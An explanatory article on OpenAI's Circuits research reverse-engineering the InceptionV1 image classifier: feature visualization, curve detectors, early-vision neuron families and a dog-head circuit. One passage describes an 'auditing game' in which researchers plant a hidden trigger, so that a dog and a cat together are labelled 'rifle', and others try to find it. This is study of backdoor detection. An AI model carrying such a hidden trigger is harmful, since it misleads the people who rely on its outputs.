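# The attempt to reverse-engineer image networks neuron by neuron, and why it was never finished

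## InceptionV1 and the tools for looking inside it, up to 2018

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is an image classifier that researchers at Google and two American universities published in 2014. It scores a photograph for each of 1,000 categories, such as "killer whale" and "cowboy boot". Between 2018 and 2021, a group at OpenAI around Chris Olah tried to work out how it does this by studying its neurons, the detectors inside it, and the numerical weights that connect them. The group then used some of the same tools on the image side of CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes as aiming to reverse engineer neural networks and fully understand the algorithms they implement. The OpenAI group explained several families of neurons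 in detail but never finished explaining the network.

### The task

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly competition on a subset of 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the competition in full. By 2014 the training set held 1,281,167 images, and the organisers kept back another 100,000 for the test. Each image has one correct label. An entry may name five categories per image, and it scores an error only if none of the five is correct.

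More than a tenth of the categories are dog breeds, and many of the network's neurons respond to fur, snouts and ears. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test fine distinctions, which brought the number of breeds to 120 by their own count. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118, leaving out wolves, foxes and wild dogs.

InceptionV1, described by Szegedy, Liu and colleagues in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), won that year's competition with an error of 6.67%. That result came from averaging seven networks over 144 crops of each image; one network with one crop had an error of 10.07%. Russakovsky and colleagues compared the winning entry with a person who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set. The person's error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for the winning entry on the same images. A second person, who had practised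 on only 100, got 12.0% wrong. Breeds and similar fine distinctions accounted for 37% of the first person's mistakes and 7% of the winning entry's.

The lead did not last. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the 2015 winner cut the error to 3.57%, and the organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, when the error was 2.25%. InceptionV1 was therefore an old, small network by the time the OpenAI group chose it.

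### How a convolutional layer computes

The network receives an image as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns one stack of grids into another. Each grid in the new stack comes from a single detector, which is a small grid of numbers called weights. The detector slides over the old stack. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. This last step is called ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit".

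In a made-up example with one input grid and no constant, the image is three pixels high and five wide, and every row is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, which forms a bright vertical bar on a dark background. The detector is a three-by-three grid of weights in which every row is −1, 0, 1. It fits over the image in three positions.

- On the left it covers 0, 0, 1 in each row. Each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, and three rows make 3.
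- In the middle it covers 0, 1, 1, which again gives 3.
- On the right it covers 1, 1, 0. Each row contributes −1, the sum is −3, and ReLU turns it into 0.

The output is 3, 3, 0. This detector responds where the image goes from dark to bright, from left to right, but not where it goes from bright to dark. A mirror-image detector, with rows of 1, 0, −1, would give 0, 0, 3.

The OpenAI group used the word "neuron" for one such detector across all its positions. (Engineers call this a channel, and some authors use "neuron" only for a channel at one position.) The toy case shows why the group cared about weights. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has a weight of 1 to each of the two detectors above. Its output is 3, 3, 3, so it fires at an edge whichever side is dark. Someone can read that directly off the weights, but only if they know what the two earlier neurons detect.

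In a real network, nobody chooses the weights. Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them all to reduce the error, over many passes through the labelled images. Researchers can read the exact value of every finished weight, but the values come with no explanation. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing Weights* that neuroscientists would highly value that access, because a map of a brain's wiring shows which cells connect, but not how strongly, or whether one excites or inhibits the other.

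### The layers of InceptionV1

The network has twelve layers of interest. The names are the ones the OpenAI group used, and the sizes come from Szegedy and colleagues.

| Layer | Positions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 |
| mixed4a, 4b, 4c | 14 × 14 | 512 each |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 |
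| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |

Later layers have smaller grids and more neurons, so they record less about where things are and more about what they are. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) summarises the progression as edges, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. After mixed5b, the network averages each neuron over its 49 positions, and a final set of weights turns the 1,024 averages into 1,000 category scores.

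The first three layers are ordinary convolutions. Each "mixed" layer runs four branches on the same input and stacks the results. The first branch uses weights that cover a single position, the second uses three-by-three grids, and the third uses five-by-five grids. The fourth takes the maximum over each small neighbourhood before applying single-position weights. In mixed3b the branches supply 128, 192, 96 and 64 neurons, which add up to the 480 in the table.

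Large grids take a lot of computation, so the three-by-three and five-by-five branches first pass their input through a bottleneck, a narrow layer of single-position weights. In mixed3b, the five-by-five branch's bottleneck reduces 256 inputs to 32, which cuts the number of weights in the branch from about 614,000 to about 85,000. The bottleneck also makes the network harder to read, because the file no longer stores the weights between a mixed3a neuron and a mixed3b neuron in that branch. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) recovers them by multiplying the bottleneck's weights by the five-by-five weights, ignoring the ReLU in between.

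InceptionV1's design keeps the network small. Szegedy and colleagues' layer-by-layer figures add up to about 6.8 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018) rounds this to 7 million and compares it with 60 million for AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, and 138 million for VGG-19, a rival from 2014.

The number of neurons in InceptionV1 depends on which units are counted. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 talk, Olah put it at about 10,000, and that figure is still used. The layers in the table add up to 5,808, and the bottlenecks add another 1,472. Getting close to 10,000 also requires counting something like the 2,304 units of two auxiliary classifiers, which are used in training but not in the finished network. That may be how the figure arose. The choice of total affects any estimate of what share of the network has been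 explained.

### Finding out what a neuron detects

The obvious way to study a neuron is to run a large set of photographs through the network, record how strongly the neuron fires on each, and look at the ones that score highest. These real images, called dataset examples, show what the neuron does in practice, including any second kind of thing it fires for, but they are less informative about why it fires. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, complained that it was unclear how many images to keep or how to combine them, and that perhaps only some part of each image was responsible. For example, many of the top images for one mixed3b neuron in *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) are clocks, but the neuron detects curves.

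Erhan and colleagues proposed to do without the photographs and build the ideal image from scratch. In their notation the goal is

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $j$, $\theta$ stands for the network's fixed weights, and $x$ is the image, whose overall magnitude $\rho$ is held constant so that the search cannot succeed by simply turning up the contrast. The procedure starts from random pixels. It computes, for every pixel at once, how the neuron's activation would change if that pixel changed slightly, and moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises it. Then it repeats until the activation stops climbing. This is the same calculus that trains a network, with the roles reversed: the weights stay put and the image changes. On small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images,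 nine different random starts mostly led to the same pattern.

The plain procedure works less well on large image classifiers, where it yields high-frequency static that excites the neuron very strongly but doesn't look like anything recognisable. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from noise and adjusted it towards "banana", but got recognisable bananas only after requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. Their images of dumbbells included a muscular arm, presumably because the training photographs did too. They also repeatedly amplified whatever a whole layer already responded to in a given picture, until birds and dogs appeared in the clouds. Two weeks later they released the code as *DeepDream* (2015), and the results got a good deal of attention as art.

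The method reached its mature form in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, November 2017), which presented pictures for every neuron in InceptionV1. Each image was optimized over 2,560 steps. At every step the image was randomly shifted by some pixels, rescaled by up to 5% and rotated by up to five degrees, to eliminate patterns that activated the neuron only in one exact alignment. To reduce static, the optimizer adjusted the image's spatial frequencies, scaled to equal energy, and a set of decorrelated colours instead of raw pixels. The more natural such constraints make a picture look, the harder it is to tell which details come from the neuron and which from the constraints. In March 2018, Olah and Satyanarayan released the software in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* as a library, Lucid, with notebooks that anyone could run in a browser.

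Feature visualization adds evidence about what causes a neuron to fire. Everything in the optimized picture is there because it made the neuron fire more, or at least because the constraints allowed it. In the 2020 talk, Olah illustrated this with neuron 409 of mixed4b. Its dataset examples are full of dogs' heads, but they would look the same if the neuron detected snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. The optimized picture contains a snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement, which suggests that the neuron detects heads.

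Photographs can also correct the impression given by an optimized image. For neuron 143 of mixed4a, a single optimized image has two eyes and some downward curves, and resembles the top of a dog's head. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized several images at once, with a reward for differences between them, some had no eyes. The neuron seemed to respond to fur texture, and the dataset examples supported this reading. They included a spoon whose surface resembled dog fur.

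Even together, the two methods leave gaps. An optimized image activates a neuron more strongly than any photograph does, and as Cammarata and colleagues note, the neuron might behave quite differently at the modest levels where it usually operates. Other researchers later tested whether the pictures help people predict what a neuron will do. The methods also showed that some neurons respond to unrelated things. Neuron 55 of mixed4e, for example, responds to cats, foxes and cars. *Feature Visualization* cited such cases as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong unit to study. It also reported that random mixtures of neurons make sense less often than single neurons do, so single neurons remained the best place to start.

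### What complete reverse engineering would mean

Voss and colleagues compare a trained network to a compiled computer program whose source code is missing. The weights correspond to the machine instructions, and the neurons to variables without names. A feature visualization supplies a name for a neuron by showing what it detects, but a full explanation also requires reading the weights.

Olah's talk set out two steps, which he called "not at all easy": correctly understand all the neurons, then understand the weights connecting them. Complete reverse engineering, in this sense, means explaining all of a network's features and weights well enough to predict its behaviour or rebuild it. (A feature is a property of the image that the network represents, with one neuron or several.) Olah, Cammarata and colleagues point out that anyone who understands part of the network should be able to predict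 what will change when they edit its weights. A stricter test is to write the weights by hand from the explanation alone and check whether the copy behaves like the original.

This is a much larger undertaking than explaining a single decision, which is what most people want when they ask why a classifier did something. The usual tool for explaining a single decision is attribution, which estimates how much each part of one image contributed to one output. If the network labels a photograph "beagle", an attribution map might highlight the ears. That may be correct and useful, but it applies only to that photograph. It doesn't explain how the network detects ears, or how it would respond to a pair of ears on a cushion. A complete account would explain how the network responds to any image.

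In 2020, Olah asked an audience how one would formalize a full understanding of InceptionV1, and offered no answer. One difficulty is the small weights. Each neuron in the five-by-five branch of mixed3b has 6,400 weights to the layer before it, once the bottleneck is multiplied out, and researchers generally look at the largest. Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much of the explanation lies in the rest.

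## 2018 to April 2020: the plan to read the network neuron by neuron

In 2018 Chris Olah began trying to work out, from the weights alone, how single neurons in an image classifier worked. According to the contribution notes in *Zoom In*, Gabriel Goh extended this work and found the first pattern that recurred across neurons, the use of negative weights to make a neuron more specialised. Nick Cammarata then traced larger and deeper circuits, which are sets of features and the weights that connect them. All three belonged to OpenAI's Clarity team, which Olah led. According to *Curve Circuits* (2021), many of the weight diagrams the team later published originated in Olah's first attempts.

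In November 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described the plan in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an account that Olah called "pretty accurate". The aim was to turn a network into code that people can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, and producing it might mean inspecting every neuron. Olah wanted this mainly for safety, so that people could check what a network had learned before they used it. The team tested its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher would alter a network, for example so that it labelled any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another had to find the alteration without looking at the network's mistakes.

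Hubinger wrote that the code would be "faithful" to the network. When a reader asked what that meant, Goh replied in the comments under Hubinger's post that exactly identical outputs are nearly impossible because computers round their arithmetic. As a working definition, Goh proposed a readable network that could replace the original with no loss of accuracy. The replacement could leave out weights that make no difference to accuracy, but Goh ruled out readable approximations. Goh added that the team was already attempting this on "a fairly sophisticated vision model".

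Olah thought it might be possible to read networks neuron by neuron because models become easier to interpret again as they improve. In his theory, very simple models are easy to read, but slightly larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to represent whole concepts and represent confused ones instead. Better models are then clearer. His example was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet, but two networks are weak evidence for such a long trend. He expected it to continue until roughly human-level performance, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become alien.

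### Three claims

*Zoom In* appeared on 10 March 2020 in Distill, an online journal that Olah had founded to make this kind of research count towards academic careers. It opened the Circuits thread, a series of short articles, each on one circuit or one small family of features. Distill introduced the thread as "early stage exploratory research" and described InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons as few enough for a group effort to tackle. Anyone could join the discussion channel and propose an article. In his talk later that year, Olah counted more than 300 members, of whom about 20 were active and about ten were researchers working on circuits.

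The essay made three claims, modeled on the three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues called their own claims "Three Speculative Claims" and argued that a strong claim is worth stating even if it may turn out to be wrong.

Their first claim is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can rigorously study and understand them. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. If the neurons' activations at some position are $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n$, a feature is a sum

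$$f = d_1a_1 + d_2a_2 + \dots + d_na_n$$

with fixed numbers $d_1, \dots, d_n$. When one of these is 1 and the rest are 0, the feature is a single neuron. Olah and colleagues usually worked with single neurons, but the wider definition allowed for features spread over several of them, which they needed because some neurons respond to unrelated things.

Many researchers doubted this first claim. Some had argued that image networks rely mainly on texture, or on patterns too faint for people to see. Others had argued that apparently meaningful neurons matter less than the unreadable ones. The question was hard to settle partly because researchers had no agreed vocabulary for distinguishing a real object detector from a texture detector that happens to fire on the same photographs. Olah and colleagues replied that, after studying individual neurons for thousands of hours, they believed the typical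 one was understandable, though often not at first sight.

The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. A circuit is a set of features, usually fewer than a dozen, and the weights between them. If $u$ and $v$ are directions in two neighbouring layers and $W$ is the table of weights between those layers' neurons, the connection between the two features is $u W v^\top$. For two single neurons, this is the weight between them. A convolutional layer has one such number for each relative position, so a five-by-five convolution gives a grid of 25. Olah and colleagues had expected a mess but reported finding orderly and often symmetrical structures.

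The third claim, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues said their evidence for this was only anecdotal. They had noticed a couple of simple features recurring in several image networks. They thought circuits research could survive without universality, but that whether it was true would affect which work was worth doing. If the strongest form of the claim held, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it on every new model. If the claim was mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

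### What would count as evidence

Interpretability researchers did not agree on how to judge one another's results. Some wanted a benchmark to score each method, and others wanted to test whether the explanations helped users. Olah and colleagues objected that both standards tend to measure whether a method is useful, while they wanted to know whether the resulting claims about the network were true. They proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism and making claims that experiments could disprove.

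A whole network is too complicated for anyone to say much about it that is both interesting and reliably true. A circuit of a few neurons is more manageable, because researchers can edit its weights and check their predictions. If the circuit is small enough, they can work out the predictions mathematically. But each statement about a circuit covers very little of what the network does. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about the whole model down into statements about circuits, but no one had yet done so.

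After the first Distill articles came out, Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, reviewed Hubinger's post. He noted that the team was inspecting weights and neurons by hand, and he didn't expect this to scale. He also argued that even if a network uses concepts people would find easy, those concepts may be very hard to recover from its wiring, a distinction the optimistic case tends to overlook. People understand their own concepts well enough, for example, but neuroscientists can't identify most of them by looking at neurons in the brain.

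Olah and colleagues set out seven kinds of evidence for what an individual neuron detects. Their example was curve detectors, a family of neurons in mixed3b that respond to curves at different angles. Later articles examined these neurons at length.

1. Feature visualization: the optimized images contain curves.
2. Dataset examples: the top photographs contain curves at the expected angle. Those that make the neuron fire moderately tend to contain imperfect curves, or curves at a slightly different angle.
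3. Synthetic examples: researchers draw curves with various angles, curvatures and backgrounds. The neuron fires only near its own angle, and does not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.
4. Joint tuning: as researchers rotate a photograph that excites one neuron, that neuron gradually falls silent and the next one in the family starts to fire.
5. Implementation: the weights coming into the neuron amount to a method for detecting curves.
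6. Use: the neurons in later layers that draw on it detect things that involve curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. Handwritten circuits: someone who understands the method sets all the weights by hand and gets neurons that behave much like the originals.

Visual neuroscientists had long used several of these tests on animals. In 2019 one of them, Brian Wandell, criticised the team for not using tuning curves, which plot how a neuron's response changes as one property of the image varies. He also urged the team to study neurons in families.

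Even together, the seven tests cannot rule out that a neuron also fires for a rare second kind of image. The fifth also leaves the many small weights unexplained. Some of the tests are harder to run in later layers. Drawing a curve takes a few lines of code, but making synthetic dogs' heads at every angle requires a three-dimensional model of a dog. Olah and colleagues expected to rely more on the weights in those layers.

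### Sorting the first 1,056 neurons

In April 2020 Distill published the thread's second article, in which Olah and the team sorted every neuron in the first five layers into families. A family is a set of neurons in one layer that detect variants of the same thing, such as one pattern at a dozen angles. The article grew out of Olah's effort to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in InceptionV1. The first five layers were the easiest place to start because they are close to the pixels and their circuits are only a few layers deep. Their 1,056 neurons make up 18% of the 5,808 in the network's twelve main layers.

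The team classified each neuron by looking at its optimized image, its dataset examples and its connections to the layers on either side. The article used each neuron's optimized image as its name. Readers could click on any image to see the neuron's 50 strongest connections to the previous layer and its 50 strongest to the next. They could therefore check whether the team had picked only the tidy cases.

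Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors make up 85% of the 64 neurons in conv2d0, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed in *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*. Gabor filters have alternating bands of positive and negative weights and respond to edges at a particular angle. Colour-contrast detectors respond where one colour meets a very different one. Researchers already knew that the first layer of an image network learns such filters, but InceptionV1's are messier than most. The team suspected that training had not adjusted the early layers very well, because the network predates some of the techniques that now make deep networks easier to train.

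Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite weights, like the two mirror-image edge detectors in the earlier worked example. In conv2d1, neurons called complex Gabors have positive weights to both members of a pair, and to several filters at similar angles. They therefore respond to an edge whichever side is dark, and are less sensitive to its exact position. Neuroscientists have found cells that behave similarly in animals' visual systems and call them complex cells. Conv2d1 also contains colour detectors that tolerate more variation than those in conv2d0.

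Detectors for simple shapes first appear in conv2d2. About a quarter of its 192 neurons respond to lines, others respond to tiny curves, corners or textures, and one detects very small circles. None of these detectors responds only to its own shape. A line detector, for example, also fires moderately for a small curve that runs along its line.

Mixed3a has a much wider variety of neurons. Curve detectors and small-circle detectors combine the tiny curves of the previous layer, and some of the circle detectors respond to eyes. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. The team also found triangle detectors, which combine several lines. Neurons in the next layer often seem to use them simply as detectors of several edges at once, or as one of many cues for a bulging outline,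 so the name "triangle detector" describes what excites these neurons but could mislead someone about what the network uses them for.

The last of the five layers, mixed3b, has over a dozen families by Dynamically Typed's count. They include spirals, S-shapes, crude detectors of very small heads, and neurons that respond to fur parting in a particular direction, probably because ImageNet contains so many dogs. The layer's boundary detectors can look like ordinary edge or curve detectors in their optimized images, but their weights show that they combine several signs of a border between objects, including changes of colour and the output of the high-low frequency detectors, and that the direction of the change hardly matters. The team suggested that the high-low frequency detectors exist because they help detect boundaries, since training only creates features that later neurons can use.

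Olah and the team called the families ad hoc and human-made. They suspected that some were real, but described many as categories of convenience or groupings they had little confidence in. A few neurons were about to get whole articles, while many had received "only a few minutes of cursory investigation".

The team had the most trouble with mixed3b. Many of its neurons have no simple description in terms of lines and colours, but are not yet specific to any object. Some seem to be partway to detecting a part of an animal but still respond to many other things. In 2020 the team could not interpret some neurons in these five layers and listed them as unsorted, even though it considered this the easiest part of the network. Gorton (2024) returned to the same layers with a newer method and found that at least some of those neurons help to represent features that people can interpret.

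Automated labelling did not solve the problem. An existing method, Network Dissection, labels each neuron with the concept in a set of annotated images that best matches its activity. It can only use concepts that someone has annotated, and it labelled many apparent curve and boundary detectors as objects with which they were weakly correlated. For example, it matched one neuron to cats when the neuron appeared to detect whiskers pointing left.

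### The black-and-white detector

One circuit in mixed3a is simple enough to explain almost completely. Before this layer, the network's colour detectors mostly compare one colour with its near-opposite, such as blue with yellow. In mixed3a some neurons respond to the absence of any colour. Almost all of the large weights coming into such a neuron are negative, and they connect it to colour detectors in conv2d2. Leaving out the positions and the smaller weights, its output is approximately

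$$y = \max(0,\; b - w_1c_1 - w_2c_2 - \dots - w_kc_k)$$

where $c_1, \dots, c_k$ are the activations of the colour detectors, the $w$'s are the sizes of the negative weights, and $b$ is whatever the neuron receives when no colour is present. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that $b$ is 1 and every $w$ is 2. A grey patch activates none of the colour detectors, so the output is 1. If any one of them reaches 0.5, the output falls to 0. In logical terms, the neuron computes NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...). The match is only rough, because a faint colour lowers the output without switching it off.

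The detector can help with classification because some ImageNet categories may contain more black-and-white photographs than others. A neuron in a later layer responds to black-and-white portraits.

### The dog-head circuit

The most elaborate circuit in *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, concerns dogs' heads. It runs through four layers, mixed3b to mixed4c. For three layers the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. Each step adds more of the animal. For instance, mixed4b has neurons for a head together with a neck. The one for left-facing animals has positive weights to the left-facing head detector only on the side of the neck where the head should be.

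At each step, the two pathways also inhibit each other through negative weights. If $l$ and $r$ stand for the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at the same place, a simplified version of one step is

$$L = \max(0,\; l - r), \qquad R = \max(0,\; r - l)$$

Clear evidence for one direction suppresses any weak response in the other pathway. The pathways merge in mixed4c, in neurons with positive weights to both. In the simplified version, the merged neuron computes $L + R$, which is 1 when exactly one of $l$ and $r$ is 1, and 0 when both are. This is the logical operation XOR, though Olah and colleagues claim only that the real circuit has some XOR-like properties.

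The merging step also depends on position. The merged neuron's positive weights to left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snout can end up at the same point whichever way the dog is facing.

Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced left and right pathways, because a network could instead recognise dogs by detecting eyes, fur and a snout jumbled together anywhere in a region, regardless of direction. InceptionV1 also has some more direct connections from detectors for parts of heads to the later head detectors. These bypass the two pathways, so the circuit only partly explains how the network detects a dog's head.

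The team called the pattern "unioning over cases," in which the network detects each case separately and then merges them. The complex Gabors in conv2d1 do the same with edges that are dark on one side or the other. Olah and colleagues called such recurring patterns circuit motifs, a term borrowed from systems biology. They thought motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits, since understanding a motif makes it easier to understand each circuit where it recurs. That would have saved a great deal of work in a project that had to get through 10,000 neurons.

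In the 2020 talk, Olah described a test of the left-right account. When the team removed the detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. This is the kind of prediction *Zoom In* had recommended, and it supports the claim that the pathway handles one direction, but it does not test the mutual inhibition or how the pathways merge. Olah and colleagues had planned a separate article that would check the rest of their account by editing the circuit's weights, but none of the nine articles in the thread is about dogs' heads.

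## June 2020 to January 2021: curve detectors, the most closely studied neurons

Ten neurons in mixed3b each respond to curves at a different angle. Chris Olah noticed in mid-2018 that they formed a family, and Nick Cammarata then investigated them in detail. The team began writing one article and ended up planning three, covering what the neurons respond to, how the weights produce those responses, and how curve detectors compare across models. The first appeared in June 2020 and the second, *Curve Circuits*, in January 2021.

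The team chose curves because other researchers might or might not accept that a neuron detects them. Nearly all researchers accept that the first layer of an image network contains edge detectors, but many doubt that later layers contain detectors for ears or cars. A curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Still, detecting curves in ordinary photographs is not trivial, and the team considered it arguably unsolved in classical computer vision. InceptionV1 was also not explicitly trained to detect curves, since its labels name only objects. The team hoped either to persuade sceptics that at least these neurons detected what they seemed to detect, or to find out exactly where the sceptics disagreed.

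### Four claims

Researchers can show fairly easily that the image contains a curve when one of these neurons fires strongly. Cammarata and the team made four claims that go further, each with its own main evidence.

- **Causality.** The neurons respond to the curve itself and not to something that tends to accompany curves. The evidence is the images that the team optimized to excite them, and a method of tracing a response back to the previous layer.
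- **Generality.** They respond to curves of many sizes, whatever the colour, brightness or texture. The team tested this with drawings.
- **Purity.** They have no meaningful second function. For this the team sorted photographs by hand, across the whole range from strong inhibition to strong firing.
- **Family.** Together the ten neurons cover every orientation. The team rotated photographs and watched one neuron take over from another.

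The optimized images always contained curves, even when the optimization also favored images that differed from one another. If a neuron had responded about equally to curves and to something unrelated, some of its images would probably have shown the other thing. But optimized images reveal little about what excites a neuron only weakly, so the team turned to photographs.

### One neuron on photographs

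Some of the photographic work was slow and manual, so the team did it for only one neuron, number 379 in mixed3b (3b:379). They expected the conclusions to hold for the other nine curve detectors.

Before ReLU replaces negative values with zero, the neuron's average value is about −200. It fires in only 11% of cases. Above zero, the frequency of activations falls exponentially as they get stronger.

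The photographs that activate the neuron most strongly contain curves that look like its optimized image. Those that activate it weakly contain curves that are too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect. When the activation before ReLU is near zero, most images contain straight lines or no arcs at all, though a few contain curves about 45 degrees off. The most strongly negative values come from curves rotated further than that. Curves at the wrong angle therefore actively suppress the neuron, which matters for the algorithm described below.

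This is the neuron whose top photographs include many clocks. To find out which part of an image was responsible, the team used the fact that the neuron's value before ReLU is a plain sum,

$$z = b + \sum_i w_i a_i$$

where the $a_i$ are the activations in mixed3a, the $w_i$ are the weights from them and $b$ is a constant. Each product $w_i a_i$ is one earlier neuron's exact contribution. The team then optimized a new image to excite the earlier neurons in proportion to the size of their contributions, whether positive or negative. The result is a kind of line drawing of whatever had influenced 3b:379 in the photograph, and these drawings consisted of curves.

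Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired on each. The team had divided the activations into bins 100 units wide and drawn the same number of images at random from each, so that rare strong activations would be well represented. He sorted the images into curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred angle. The four labels separated cleanly by activation.

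The neuron fired on many images in which Cammarata had seen no curve. When the team traced those responses back, the drawings showed faint curves he had missed. He had found faint curves hard to judge because he began to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of images. The team concluded that in these cases the neuron was a "superhuman curve detector".

That conclusion is plausible but harder to check than the labelling. The drawings are built from neurons in mixed3a, and the neurons with the largest weights to 3b:379 detect curves and lines themselves. If one of them fired by mistake, the drawing would still show a curve. So the method shows that 3b:379 fired because earlier curve and line detectors did, which rules out clocks as the cause, but it can't independently confirm that the photograph contained a curve.

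### Why the neuron has no simple accuracy score

The team did not publish precision and recall, the obvious measures of a detector, for 3b:379 because the neuron's strong activations are so rare that both numbers would be misleading. Precision is the share of a detector's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it detects.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that the neuron is run on a million patches of photographs. It fires strongly on 100, all of them clear curves, and is silent on 890,000, none of which contains a curve. If the person labelling the patches mistakenly sees a curve in 1% of the silent ones, the neuron will appear to have missed 8,900 curves. Its measured recall for strong firing would be 100 out of 9,000, or about 1%, almost entirely because of the labeller's errors. Its precision would be near 100% if only strong activations counted as detections,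 but much lower if every activation above zero did, since the great majority are weak.

When the team weighted each activation range by how often it occurs, most of the images labelled as curves in the real data also came from the range where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. Labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves seemed to explain at least part of this.

The team proposed to weight each case by how strongly the neuron fires. If $p(a)$ is the frequency of activation level $a$, and $q(a)$ is the share of images at that level that contain a curve or an imperfect curve, then their share of the neuron's total output is

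$$\frac{\int_0^\infty a\,p(a)\,q(a)\,da}{\int_0^\infty a\,p(a)\,da}$$

On this measure, one activation of 1,000 counts as much as a hundred activations of 10. That makes some sense, because a later neuron receives the activation multiplied by a weight, so a strong activation has more influence. The measure may even understate the importance of strong activations, since some parts of the network pass on only the highest value in a neighbourhood.

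For 3b:379 the share was 55%. The team considered this consistent with a real curve detector and attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. But that is a lot to explain this way, and the labels alone are not enough to tell how much of it was really curves. The experiment makes a common second function unlikely, and the team claimed only that any second function would have to be rare. The neuron could still respond weakly to a variety of other things.

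### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Photographs aren't labeled with the angle and radius of each curve in them. Rotating the photographs was still enough to support the claim that the neurons form a family, because each neuron's response peaked smoothly around its preferred angle.

To vary other properties, the team drew its own simple curves. The best ones raised the neurons' activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and had about the same angle and curvature as the optimized images. According to Olah and colleagues, the neurons respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. But they tolerate a wide range around that, and respond about the same whether the shape is an outline, filled in or coloured.

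When the team plotted 3b:379's response against angle and curvature, the active region was roughly a triangle. The neuron responded to a nearly straight curve only within a narrow range of angles, and to a tight curve within a much wider one. One would expect this of a curve detector, since a tight arc bends through more directions, and a full circle contains a curve at every orientation.

Even a straight edge excites the neurons a little if its orientation is right, so they might respond to any shape with the right orientation, including curves. To test this, the team drew angles, each made of two straight lines meeting at a point. A neuron responded when either line matched the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly to the angle whose two sides together came closest to that curve. The team then rounded off the corner in steps, and the peak response rose with every step.

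These results support the description "curve detector", but the neurons have no sharp cutoff and also respond weakly to edges and angles. The team regarded these weak responses as a natural consequence of how the network detects curves, not as a second function. The weights support this view, because the curve neurons take some of their input from line detectors.

Similar neurons exist in four successive layers. Conv2d2 has detectors for sets of small nested curves, and others for lines with shorter lines sticking out of them. Mixed3a has proper curve detectors, but they also respond weakly to curves rotated 180 degrees from their preferred angle. The team called these responses echoes, and they are gone in mixed3b. In mixed4a, neurons become harder to classify as curve detectors. Neuron 406 of that layer looks like a detector for upward-facing curves with some confusing extra responses,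 but the photographs that activate it most strongly show the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle. The team thought it was better described as detecting a tilted circle in three dimensions, but acknowledged that this was a judgement call.

### Weak points

The plot of drawn curves also showed that the neurons are fragile. The triangle has ragged edges, where a barely visible change in angle or curvature shifts the response by several standard deviations. The drawings varied only in those two properties, but an image has about 150,000 pixel values, so the team expected that someone who could change all of them would find much worse failures. Edge detectors as early as conv2d1 have the same problem.

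This qualifies the generality claim. The neurons largely ignore colour and texture, but they can react sharply to a tiny change in the property they are supposed to measure. "Detects curves at this angle" is a good summary of the average response, but it does not reliably predict the response to a particular drawing, so it falls short of complete reverse engineering.

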